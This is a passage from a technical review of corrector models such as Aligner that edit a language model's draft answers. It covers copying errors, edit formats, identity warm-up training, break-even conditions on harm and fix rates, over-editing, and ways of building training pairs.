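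Ji and colleagues plotted this value at every layer for the first 20 output tokens of two examples. In one example the values were high, which suggests active correction, and in the other Aligner tended to copy. The two plots differed mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers determine how much to correct, based on the quality of the draft, and that the middle and late layers apply that amount of correction.

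In the last step, they added a multiple of V to Aligner's internal vectors as it wrote. Depending on the multiple, the output ranged from a direct copy of the draft to much heavier correction than usual. They measured the amount of correction by dividing the edit distance by the draft's length and averaging over a dataset. This average rose with the multiple of V, and a straight line accounts for about 93% of the variation (R² of about 0.93).

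The steering result is good evidence that Aligner's tendency to edit depends on something close to a single adjustable quantity. It fits the earlier picture of copying and changing as competing tendencies, with V shifting the balance. But edit distance counts harmful and useful changes equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heavier corrections were better.

The claim about early layers is weaker because it rests on two displayed examples. These also have different questions and drafts, and differences in the input would show up first in early layers. The direction V may partly reflect the style of corrected answers as well as the act of correcting. A draft and its correction have identical vectors until their words differ, so V comes entirely from the text after that point. A stronger test would transplant early-layer vectors from a run that corrects into a run that copies, and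 check whether the second run starts to correct.

The simplicity of this mechanism does not imply that a small corrector can learn complex corrections, although Ji and colleagues take it as a sign that one can. The direction sets how much to change but contains no information about which words to write, and a much larger model might have the same kind of direction. They tested only one model size, so the experiment cannot show how the ability to correct depends on capacity.

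### Errors in copied text

Small error rates add up over a full answer. If a corrector copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it reproduces 200 tokens without a mistake 82% of the time, but with probability 0.99, only 13% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training lowers the average loss per token but does not guarantee that any long output is exact. It adds that training models to be helpful and concise may encourage them to summarize or restructure instead of copying.

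In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on copying random strings and passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models reproduced the required text exactly in 51.9% of cases on average. Some of the failures had little to do with copying. On contracts, where the models also had to find the right clauses and put them into a structured format, the average was only 13.7%. Fine-tuning on these tasks raised the overall average to 91.3%, which is encouraging for correctors, which are also trained on text that is mostly copied.

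Zhang, Gao and colleagues also measured how far the correct next token's score was above the highest score of any other token. Most correctly copied tokens had a large lead, and errors clustered where the lead was small. One model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied everything around it correctly. Others stopped at the end of a sentence when they should have gone on, or continued past the end of the passage.

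Generation settings can shrink this lead. Ji and colleagues list a frequency penalty of 1.2 and a temperature of 0.3 for Aligner. They don't define the penalty, but in common software it subtracts 1.2 from a token's score for each time the token has already appeared in the output. This discourages repetition, but an exact copy has to repeat whatever the draft repeats. After five uses of "and", its score is 6 points lower, so an unused alternative scores higher if "and" was less than 6 points ahead.

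A low temperature makes this effect stronger. The software usually divides the scores by the temperature after applying the penalty, so each earlier use lowers a token's score by 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 points. This cuts the token's odds relative to an unused alternative by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The effect is largest for common words and punctuation, and it grows with the length of the draft.

One of Aligner's published examples may show the result. A user had built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama2-70B-Chat replied with congratulations and an offer of help. Aligner-13B copied the first three sentences exactly and added one about the shelf being sturdy. It then began the draft's sentence about questions and concerns but finished it with words from the draft's last sentence. Both sentences contain "if you have any". It then copied most of the last sentence in its proper place, so part of the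 draft's ending appears twice. Finally, it added a sentence of more than 60 words that drifts into "how exactly how they should go about achieving what they want achieved".

The misplaced ending looks like a copying error caused by two similar sentences. The frequency penalty could explain the long final sentence, because the output already contained four full stops by then, which would lower the score of another by 4.8. The same sentence uses "&" where "and" would be normal. The paper doesn't state which settings produced this example, and one output isn't enough to establish the cause. An easy test would be to rerun the same drafts with the penalty set to zero.

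Larger models also alter text they should leave alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), models asked to make only grammar edits still changed the meaning of essays significantly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models were asked to make an edit and then undo it, so a perfect model would return the original document. After one round trip, the three best models scored 94% to 97% for similarity to the original. After ten, they had lost about 25% of the content on average. A corrector usually makes a single pass over a much shorter text, so the score after one round trip is more relevant, though it still includes errors that a reader might not notice.

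### Writing only the changes

Like the grammar taggers mentioned earlier, a corrector can write only its edits and let ordinary software apply them. This avoids mistakes in copying because the software leaves the rest of the draft unchanged. The table shows the sink correction in four formats. Positions count the gaps between words, starting with 0 before the first word and ignoring commas, so "4–5" means the fifth word.

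| Format | What the corrector produces | Amount of output |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Rinse the sink first use bleach without any vinegar and scrub it well | 13 words |
| Tags | keep × 4; replace with "use"; keep; replace with "without any"; keep × 5 | 12 tags |
| Numbered spans | 4–5 use; 6–7 without any | 4 numbers and 3 words |
| New words with context | first **use** bleach; bleach **without any** vinegar | 7 words |

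The tagging system LaserTagger (2019) can keep a word, delete it or add a phrase in front of it, while GECToR (2020) has a larger set of operations designed for grammar. A tagger still outputs a tag for every word of the draft, but predicting them all at once makes it faster. It can also learn from less data because it doesn't have to learn to reproduce the words it keeps. In experiments, LaserTagger beat full rewriting when training examples were scarce.

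This approach limits the edits LaserTagger can make. It can add only phrases from a fixed list, which might contain "use" but probably not a warning about chlorine gas. Moving a clause is also awkward, because LaserTagger has to delete it in one place and insert it word for word in another. EdiT5 (2022) deals with both problems by adding a step that reorders the kept words and a decoder that writes new ones freely.

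Language models can also write the edits as text. Zhang, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *Predicting Compact Phrasal Rewrites with Large Language Models for ASR Post Editing*, compared several formats for correcting transcripts from a speech recognizer. Their results on clear recordings were as follows, where the error rate is the percentage of words wrong after correction:

| Format | Error rate | Average output length |
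|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.6% | – |
| Full text | 2.7% | 20 |
| Numbered spans | 3.4% | 4 |
| New words with context | 3.0% | 6 |

Numbered spans cut the output by 80% but lost some of the accuracy. The model has to count words, and if it is off by one, the software replaces the wrong word. Context words make the location easier to specify, but the software has to discard the edit if they don't match the draft, and they can also match in more than one place. The software recovered the intended text for 96.8% of the reference edits with one context word on each side, and for 99.8% with three. In a text as short as the sink answer, three context words on each side would make the edits longer than the full correction. Zhang, Stahlberg and Kumar trained every format on the same recordings, so their results don't show whether a model needs fewer examples to learn to produce shorter outputs.

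These formats suit transcripts because the errors are few and local, but they work less well for changes of tone. If a corrector replaces every other word in a 200-word answer, numbered spans require 200 numbers and 100 words, which is more than writing the answer again. If it replaces a one-sentence refusal with a paragraph of advice, it can keep almost none of the draft.

General-purpose models don't necessarily get the same benefit from editing tools. Laban and colleagues let four models read and write files and run code instead of writing out each document in full. Their final scores fell by an average of 6 points, partly because the models still tended to rewrite whole files. The models in the transcript study, by contrast, had been fine-tuned to write edits.

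Diffusion language models offer another way to leave text in place, since they can predict all the tokens of a text at once and replace only those that seem unlikely. This depends on identifying the wrong tokens. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, changed one token in working programs so that they failed their tests. Three existing diffusion models gave the wrong token the lowest probability in only 9% to 18% of cases. Further rounds of revision lowered one model's repair rate from 77.6% to 73.2%, because it overwrote correct tokens and left errors in place. Training on inputs with visible wrong tokens, with the correct tokens as targets, made the errors easier to find. Every error in this benchmark kept the number of tokens the same, so the results don't cover insertions like the "any" in the sink correction.

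## How is leaving a good draft alone made the default?

A good upstream model writes many drafts that need no correction, so the corrector should usually return the draft unchanged. Ji and colleagues borrowed their method for encouraging this from ResNet, whose design makes it easy for a layer to pass its input through unchanged.

### Starting from the identity

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the images used to train it. In principle, the deeper network could always do as well, because 20 of its layers could copy the shallower network while the rest passed their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

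Their remedy was to have each block of layers compute only a change. If H(x) is the output that a block should produce from the input x, the block learns

F(x) = H(x) − x

and a shortcut connection adds x back. To pass its input through unchanged, the block only has to push its weights toward zero. He and colleagues expected this to help when the best function is closer to the identity than to one that always outputs zero. In ordinary networks, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 27.9% to 28.5%. In ResNet, it lowered the error from 27.9% to 25.0%.

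The ordinary and residual networks had the same number of parameters, so the result shows that a residual can be easier to learn, not that it takes less capacity. Ji and colleagues write that ResNet dealt with vanishing gradients, a weakening of the training signal as it passes back through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why the ordinary networks were hard to train, because the gradients in those networks were healthy. A follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), extended the direct path through the whole network, which made a version with 1,001 layers easier to train.

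Some later methods start exactly at the identity. LoRA fine-tunes a model with few trainable parameters by adding the product of two small matrices to a larger weight matrix. One of the small matrices starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. In residual policy learning, a network adds corrections to the actions of an existing robot controller. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the robot initially moves as it would under the controller alone. Adapters, which are small layers added to a trained network, usually start close to the identity.

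A corrector that writes out the full text doesn't start out copying the draft. Ji and colleagues built theirs from Gemma-2B and two Llama 2 models, which won't necessarily return a draft unchanged when asked to edit it. LoRA doesn't solve this, because its zero setting reproduces the language model's behaviour rather than the draft. The corrector has to learn from examples to copy by default.

### Aligner's identity warm-up

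Aligner trains the corrector in two stages. The first is an identity warm-up on query-answer-answer (Q-A-A) examples, in which the target is the draft itself. The corrector then trains on query-answer-correction (Q-A-C) examples, starting from the warm-up's parameters.

Ji and colleagues tested the warm-up with a training set of 50,000 examples. They turned 2%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these into Q-A-A examples and compared the resulting correctors on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of questions about harmful topics. They report on their project page that 20%, or 10,000 examples, gave the best results, and that correctors with a warm-up typically did better than those without one.

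The paper instead states that the benefit peaks when the proportion is "10k to 50k", but these are counts of examples, and the largest warm-up tested had 25,000. If the intended range is 10% to 50%, it covers three of the four shares tested. The paper leaves the right share as an open question, saying that finding it is difficult and would take more training resources.

The test also measures the quality of the final answers, not how many good drafts came through unchanged. The warm-up may help only because the corrector learns the task faster once it can copy. Ji and colleagues also don't restrict the Q-A-A examples to good drafts. Even a dangerous answer can be its own target in the warm-up, so the corrector learns to copy in general and has to learn which drafts to copy from the second stage. That stage includes some good drafts left unchanged, because the annotators kept answers that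 already met the project's principles.

After both stages, Aligner still changes many drafts substantially. On average, it made GPT-4's answers 61% longer, more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, and shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's by 26%. Some of these changes are probably useful, since a bare refusal can benefit from an explanation. But the averages would have moved much less if Aligner usually copied these models' drafts.

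### The break-even condition

Suppose that every draft is either good or bad. Let p be the share of good drafts, r the fix rate (the share of bad drafts that the corrector makes good) and h the harm rate (the share of good drafts that it makes bad). After correction, the share of good answers is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

This is higher than p only if

(1 − p)r > ph

so the harm rate has to stay below r(1 − p)/p. For a corrector that fixes 30% of bad drafts, the limits are:

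| Share of good drafts | Highest tolerable harm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The better the upstream model, the smaller the share of good drafts the corrector can spoil before it does more harm than good. The table probably understates this effect, because a stronger model's remaining errors tend to be harder to fix, which lowers r too. Copying errors alone can use up much of this margin. A corrector that copies each token correctly with probability 0.999 alters about 18% of 200-token drafts. If 90% of the drafts are good, correction stops producing a net gain once about one in five of those alterations spoils a good answer, even if the corrector does no other harm.

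Shared tasks on post-editing machine translations include a baseline that returns every translation unchanged. A system that scores below this baseline has made the translations worse. The baseline became much harder to beat when neural translation systems began producing better drafts.

Ji and colleagues' main measure is the share of comparisons in which the correction beat the draft, minus the share in which it lost. This corresponds to (1 − p)r − ph, and it was negative in a few of their tests. It doesn't separate fixes from harm, so a score of 20% could come from 20 wins and no losses in 100 comparisons, or from 50 wins and 30 losses.

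The results of Welleck and colleagues do let us calculate h and the fix rate separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 8.57% of the drafts were right. Correcting every draft raised this to 21.26%, and correcting only the wrong ones raised it to 24.22%. The 2.96-point difference comes from right drafts that the corrector spoiled, so h, the share of right drafts spoiled, is 2.96/8.57, or about 35%. The fix rate, the share of wrong drafts corrected, is (24.22 − 8.57)/91.43, or about 17%.

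The break-even share of good drafts is r/(r + h), which here is about 33%. This corrector more than doubled the accuracy of a weak upstream model, but at the same rates it would lower the accuracy of any model that solves more than a third of the problems. A model that solves half of them would lose about 9 points. The harm rate also depends heavily on the task. On an easier mixture of arithmetic problems, the same calculation gives a fix rate of 57% and a harm rate of 10%, so the break-even share is 86%.

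### How much recent models over-edit

An edit can be unnecessary without making the answer wrong, so the harm rate misses some over-editing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured it on 400 short Python functions. They put one or two small bugs into each function and asked language models to repair it. Because they knew the smallest repair, they could calculate how much more a model had changed:

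excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(smallest repair, buggy code)

d is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. Only repairs that passed the tests were counted. In one case where a one-line change was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered it to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Aligner's instruction is only to give a more helpful and harmless answer, with no mention of preserving the draft.

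Larger models did not reliably edit less, so over-editing is not simply a sign of too little capacity. Within one family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The models often added unrequested checks or solved the whole task again in a different way. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 of the heavily edited repairs and judged that about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes. Every function in the study had a bug, though, so the results don't show what models do with code that needs no repair.

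Grammatical error correction has the same problem. Researchers there measure precision, the share of a system's edits that are right, and recall, the share of the necessary edits that it makes. They usually combine the two in a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision because a wrong correction does a learner more harm than a missed error:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that language models given only a prompt, with or without a few examples, systematically rewrite sound passages. Putting several sentences into one prompt made models from several families edit less often, possibly because their attention is spread over more text. With this method and a list of the errors to correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within 0.38 points of the best single fine-tuned model.

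*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) instead keeps only the individual edits that get enough votes. This needs no fine-tuning, and raising the threshold leaves only the edits with the highest confidence. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) deliberately makes a model over-correct so that it catches more errors, then revises the result. The revision is the difficult step, and when general-purpose models such as GPT-4 Turbo did it from a prompt, recall rose but precision fell.

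### Error-free examples and a bias toward keeping

Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) trained their grammar tagger, GECToR, in three stages. They first used nine million sentences with artificial errors, then real sentences with errors, and finally a smaller set that included error-free sentences.

They then made the tagger more cautious without retraining it. They added a constant to the probability of the "keep" tag, and had the tagger leave a sentence alone if its estimated probability of containing an error was below a set minimum. On one standard test, precision rose from 66.7% to 77.5%, recall fell from 49.9% to 40.2%, and the F0.5 score improved from 62.5 to 65.3. A corrector that writes the full text has no "keep" tag to adjust. The nearest equivalent in Aligner is to subtract a multiple of the correction direction.

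Training data offers another form of control. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, fine-tuned a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters on three mixtures of sentences:

| Training data | Share of sentences with errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
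| Original mixture | about two thirds | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Extra error-free sentences | about 40% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

Each extra example used a corrected sentence as both input and target. The model was therefore trained to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat" and to leave "Alice has a cat" as it is. A corrector like Aligner would be given the corrected answer as a draft and trained to return it. Unlike Aligner's warm-up, such examples never teach the corrector to copy the faulty draft, and they show it how an answer to change differs from one to keep.

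Researchers used to remove unchanged sentences from the training data because networks trained from scratch made too few corrections. Modern language models tend to make too many. The right share of copying examples therefore depends on the model the corrector starts from, so Aligner's 20% may not suit other models.

The order of training matters as well. In a separate experiment, Staruch and colleagues left the error-free sentences of their last dataset until the end, while Aligner's warm-up puts copying first. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for this final stage:

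| Learning rate in the final stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000002 | 69.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.6 | 48.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 77.5 | 40.2 |
| 0.0000005 | 79.7 | 24.8 |

At the highest rate, the model missed three quarters of the errors. Training on copying last gives strong control over the default, but a small misjudgement makes the model edit too little. Aligner trains on copying first, so the later training on corrections may instead weaken the model's tendency to copy. Ji and colleagues varied the share of copying examples but not when they appeared in training.

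### Gates and inspectors

A gate decides whether a draft goes to the corrector at all. Welleck and colleagues' 24.22% is the result of a perfect gate, but that gate relied on the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. A real gate sends on some good drafts and misses some bad ones. If it sends on a share s of the bad drafts and a share t of the good ones, correction helps when

(1 − p) · s · r > p · t · h

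If 90% of drafts are good and the corrector fixes 30% of the bad ones it receives, a gate that sends on 80% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones raises the highest tolerable harm rate from 3.3% to about 27%. The system loses a fifth of the fixes it could have made, but only 17% of drafts reach the corrector, which also saves time and money. This calculation assumes that the gate and the corrector make unrelated mistakes. If both take the same unusual but good answers for bad ones, the gate helps less.

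Ngweta and colleagues built gates, which they call inspectors, for their ethics, factuality and helpfulness correctors. They made each inspector by fine-tuning BERT, a small model often used to classify text, on 70,000 drafts labelled 0 and 70,000 corrections labelled 1. If an answer scores below 0.5, the matching corrector revises it. The inspectors then score the new version, so one correction can make another unnecessary.

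They also applied each corrector to every draft, without inspectors. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the corrected answer to the draft when the correctors were versions of a small model called Phi-2:

| Upstream model | Ethics corrector only | Factuality corrector only | Helpfulness corrector only | All three, with inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 82.3% | 79.2% |
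| Llama-2-13B | 73.1% | 56.6% | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 75.8% | 52.1% | 82.8% | 82.7% |

Ngweta and colleagues recommend the combination because it did well more consistently than the individual correctors. However, the helpfulness corrector alone did slightly better in all three rows. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the inspectors, because the number of correctors also changes.

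The test also gives the inspectors little chance to show their value. Ngweta and colleagues count a win only when the corrected answer scores higher than the draft. When an inspector leaves a draft alone, the two answers are identical, so it can't win even if leaving the draft alone was the right decision. The three upstream models also were not trained as chat assistants, so probably few of their drafts were good enough to leave alone. A fairer test would use a strong upstream model and count how many good drafts each system spoils.

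The threshold of 0.5 should also change with the upstream model. An inspector trained on equal numbers of drafts and corrections gives a score of 0.5 when the text fits both groups equally well. If 90% of real drafts are good, that score corresponds to only a 10% chance that the draft is bad. Correcting a draft that has a chance b of being bad pays off when

b · r > (1 − b) · h

With a fix rate of 30% and a harm rate of 10%, correcting a draft helps on average only if b, the chance that the draft is bad, is above 25%. If the inspector's score were the true chance that a draft is good, the system should correct every draft that scores below 0.75. But an inspector trained on equal numbers of good and bad drafts scores drafts too low when 90% of them are good. It gives a draft with a 75% chance of being good a score of only 0.25, so its threshold should fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

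### Correctors that change almost nothing

A corrector can also become too cautious. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer mathematics problems and then correct its own answers. They compared several kinds of training data:

- STaR uses the model's own successful corrections.
- Pair-SFT, based on the work of Welleck and colleagues, pairs wrong answers with right ones to the same problem.
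- The extended version of each adds examples in which both answers are right.

They also developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs instead of supplying target texts. They report fixes and harm as shares of all problems. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right first answers gives the rates below:

| Training | Fix rate | Harm rate | Break-even share of good drafts |
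|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| STaR | 12.1% | 35.4% | 25% |
| STaR, extended | 5.6% | 4.1% | 58% |
| Pair-SFT | 11.3% | 6.9% | 62% |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 0% | 0% | – |
| SCoRe | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

The extra examples made STaR much less likely to break correct answers, but halved the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. With them, Pair-SFT fixed no wrong answers and broke no correct ones. Even without them, the models trained on supervised corrections often made no edits.

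One possible reason is that a corrector that can't find the errors does best by copying. Suppose ten tokens in a 200-token draft need changing, but the corrector can't tell which. Copying is right for 95% of the tokens, so the corrector gives each token of the draft a probability of about 0.95. Software that always chooses the most probable token will then return the draft unchanged, even if every training example contained a correction. Kumar and colleagues chose tokens this way in their main tests. Errors in mathematics are often hard to find, which may be why their models stopped editing while Aligner, which deals largely with tone and safety, did not.

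Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem either. A model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer, or by writing the best answer it can at once and then repeating it. Training drifted toward repetition. SCoRe's first stage therefore rewards a better second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. Its second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

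bonus = α · (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus favours fixes and penalizes changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A separate corrector doesn't need this bonus. Training it doesn't change the upstream model, so the first answer's reward is fixed. The bonus then only multiplies the difference in reward between a good and a bad correction by 1 + α, which doesn't change the best strategy. A plain reward for good final answers already favours the corrector with the highest value of (1 − p)r − ph. A developer who considers spoiling a good answer worse than missing a bad one would have to add a separate penalty for harm.

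Kumar and colleagues also found that, as supervised training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. A separate corrector could have similar trouble if an update to the upstream model changes its drafts.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discourage unnecessary edits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair code. Each repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and each failed repair received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 received less than a failed one.

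This model repaired 78.2% of programs with kinds of bug that were absent from the training data, with an average excess of 0.050. A model trained by supervised learning on the smallest repairs fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with new ones. Its successful repairs were still small, but it had learned to reverse particular errors rather than to repair code with few changes. A model rewarded only for passing the tests repaired 73.5% of programs with new kinds of bug, but its average excess was higher, at 0.189.

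Training with LoRA produced nearly the same restraint as training all the parameters, with an excess of 0.051. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making small edits is mostly a preference, not a new skill. If the same holds for chatbot answers, even a small corrector should have enough capacity to learn when to leave a draft alone, provided it can recognise a good one.

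## Which draft and correction pairs teach useful edits?

A corrector learns from its training pairs what to change in a draft and how much to keep. Ideally, each draft resembles what the upstream model will write, and each correction fixes the draft's faults and leaves the rest unchanged. Such pairs are scarce because people seldom save both a flawed answer and a lightly corrected version, so developers either pay for edits or build pairs from other material.

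| Kind of pair | Who writes the draft | Who writes the target | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited drafts | Language models | A person or a strong model that has read the draft | Close, if the editor is restrained |
| Sampled pairs | The upstream model or the corrector | The same models, in another attempt | Varies, but sampling can favour close pairs |
| Reference targets | The upstream model | Usually a person who never saw the draft | Not controlled |
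| Prompted pairs | A model asked for a bad answer | The same model, after a critique | Varies |
| Planted errors | A model that damages a correct answer | The makers of an existing dataset | Usually one error |
| Preference pairs | Usually a model, in the answer that people rejected | Usually a model, in the answer that people preferred | Often far |

### How Aligner's editors worked

Ji and colleagues gathered questions from public collections, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and had 27,000 left after removing duplicates. Eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answered them. Filtering reduced the answers to 57,000 question-answer pairs, about two per question. Editors then corrected the answers, and a final filtering left 50,000 question-answer-correction triples.

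GPT-4 wrote about 43.19% of the corrections, human annotators 27.10% and Llama2-70B-Chat 6.69%. The remaining 23% have no named editor. If the percentages refer to the 57,000 pairs, the three editors produced about 43,900 corrections, so at least 6,100 of the final 50,000 triples came from another source. If they refer to the 50,000 triples, about 11,500 did. Some of these may be good answers kept unchanged, but the paper doesn't give a count. The count matters because the share of unchanged answers affects how readily the corrector copies the draft.

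When GPT-4 or Llama2-70B-Chat edits an answer, it receives the question, the answer, a set of rules and a critique explaining how the answer breaks them. Its instructions are to neutralize the harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave a harmless answer as it is.

The worked example in the same prompt does the opposite. In it, a user wants to embarrass someone in revenge. The original answer first advises the user to stop dwelling on the matter, then suggests petty acts of revenge. Deleting the second sentence would have removed most of the harm. The edited version replaces the whole answer with new advice about confidence and self-worth, and the longest run of words it shares with the original is "revenge, focus on". Language models tend to follow examples closely, so this one may have led GPT-4 to rewrite answers that needed only a deletion.

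Human annotators worked in two stages to handle harmlessness and helpfulness separately. They first used the question and the draft to write a safe answer, then used all three to write the final correction. For the stained sink, the safe answer might only remove the vinegar, and the final correction might add a warning about chlorine gas. Aligner probably learned some of its tendency to add explanations from the second stage, since the published instructions for the model editors cover only removing harm. Each stage can move the text further from the draft, and the corrector has to learn the combined change.

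### Finding pairs in a pool of samples

Welleck and colleagues built their pairs without editors, by sampling several answers to each question from the upstream model and scoring every answer with a value function v. For mathematics, v is 1 if the program gives the right result and 0 otherwise. For sentences that must include certain keywords, v is the share of those keywords present. Any two answers to the same question with different scores form a pair, with the lower-scoring one as the draft y and the higher-scoring one as the target y′.

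Many of these pairs are unrelated attempts, so the training procedure favours large improvements and close matches. It samples a pair with probability proportional to

exp(α · [v(y′) − v(y)] + β · s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

where s measures the similarity of the two texts, and α and β set the weight of improvement and similarity. Z(y) is the total over all available corrections of the same draft, so a draft with fifty better alternatives counts no more than one with two.

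As an invented example, suppose the keywords are "dog", "park", "throw", "catch" and "frisbee", and the draft is "A dog runs in the park", which has two of the five. Candidate A, "Throw the frisbee in the park and the dog will catch it", has all five. Candidate B, "A dog runs in the park to catch a frisbee", has four but keeps the whole draft. The improvements are 0.6 and 0.4. If the similarities are 0.4 and 0.9 and α is 5, the outcome depends on β:

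| β | Exponent for A | Exponent for B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 27% | 73% |

A high β therefore teaches smaller edits, even when they leave a fault in place.

When v can only be 0 or 1, every pair has an improvement of exactly 1. The α term is then the same for all corrections of a draft and cancels out, so their sampling weights depend only on similarity. Switching to uniform sampling therefore removes just the preference for similar targets. When Welleck and colleagues did this on arithmetic problems, accuracy fell only from 78.24% to 77.25%. Dropping the requirement that the target be better than the draft lowered accuracy to 62.35%, so correctness mattered far more than similarity for these problems.

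After each round of training, the corrector's outputs are added to the pool, where they can serve as drafts or targets. This step, called exploration, matters most when the upstream model rarely answers correctly, because a question with no right answer in the pool produces no pairs. On GSM8K, exploration raised accuracy from 17.60% to 23.96%.

The method depends on a value function that is reliable and takes little compute. Running a program meets both requirements, but no comparable test exists for whether a chatbot's reply is kind or wise. A developer could use another model's scores, but the corrector would then learn to produce whatever that model scores highly, which could include longer answers.

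### Targets written without the draft in view

Many tasks already have datasets of questions with good answers. Vernikos and colleagues used these answers as targets for LMCor, so they only had to generate the drafts. They prompted the upstream model with a few worked examples, then took four random samples and one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token. This gave them about 35,000 training examples for restaurant descriptions and 204,000 for news summaries.

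The people who wrote these summaries never saw the drafts, so a target summary may share little wording with the draft it is paired with. On news summaries, Vernikos and colleagues found that LMCor scored slightly below a model of the same size that they had fine-tuned on the articles alone (16.50 against 16.98 on ROUGE-2), even though LMCor also received the articles. They attribute this to noise from poor drafts. LMCor could in principle have learned to ignore the drafts, but it didn't in this case.

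Preference data can have the same problem. Each example contains two answers to one question and a label showing which one people preferred. A developer can treat the rejected answer as the draft and the chosen one as the target, and large public collections are free to use. But the two answers are often separate attempts, and training on such a pair teaches the corrector to answer the question again instead of editing the draft. For the sink, the chosen answer might be "Cover the stains with baking soda, wait ten minutes and wipe them off". Its edit distance from the bleach-and-vinegar draft is 11, compared with 3 for the edited correction, and the only words the two answers share are "the", "with" and "and".

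A preference label also only compares two answers. The chosen answer may still be harmful if the rejected one was worse, and the rejected answer may be good. Unless the developer adds identity pairs, every draft in the data has a different text as its target, so nothing teaches the corrector to leave a good draft alone. Keeping only pairs with a small edit distance, or giving them more weight as Welleck and colleagues do, would help with the first problem but would not teach the corrector when to make no edit.

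Ji and colleagues also trained correctors on three public preference collections. These correctors generally did as well as or better than models they had fine-tuned directly on preferences. They didn't compare preference pairs with edited triples under otherwise equal conditions, so the results don't show what the editors' work adds. One reason they gave for building their own set was that Alpaca-7B had written all the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three collections.

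### Drafts written to be wrong

Developers can also ask a model to write the flawed drafts. Ngweta and colleagues gave Falcon-40B five examples and a few principles, which for the ethics corrector included care, politeness and fairness. Four of the examples contained a poor answer, a critique based on the principles and an improved answer. In the fifth, the original answer was already good. Falcon-40B then wrote all three parts for new questions, which were also synthetic and built by combining question types with topics. This produced a little over 100,000 examples for each criterion. A developer can change the criterion by changing only the principles and examples.

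The drafts are the weak point of this method. Falcon-40B wrote them after seeing four examples of bad answers, so their faults are probably more obvious than the mistakes a model makes when trying to help. A corrector trained on them may learn to spot crude faults and miss subtle ones. Ngweta and colleagues note that Falcon-40B can also use the same prompt to improve a real answer from another model. They reject this for everyday use because Falcon-40B is large and slow to run, but a developer could do it once, offline, to turn real drafts into training pairs.

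He, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Generate Then Correct*, create faulty drafts by adding errors to correct answers. Their task is to extract opinions from restaurant reviews, each with four parts: the thing reviewed, its category, the words expressing the opinion, and whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. For each training sentence, the language model DeepSeek-R1 writes five faulty drafts. Four have an error in a different part each, and the fifth has an error in a randomly chosen part. The target is the dataset's own answer. A filter removes duplicates and drafts that don't fit the required format. For each sentence, they also add an identity pair, whose draft is already correct.

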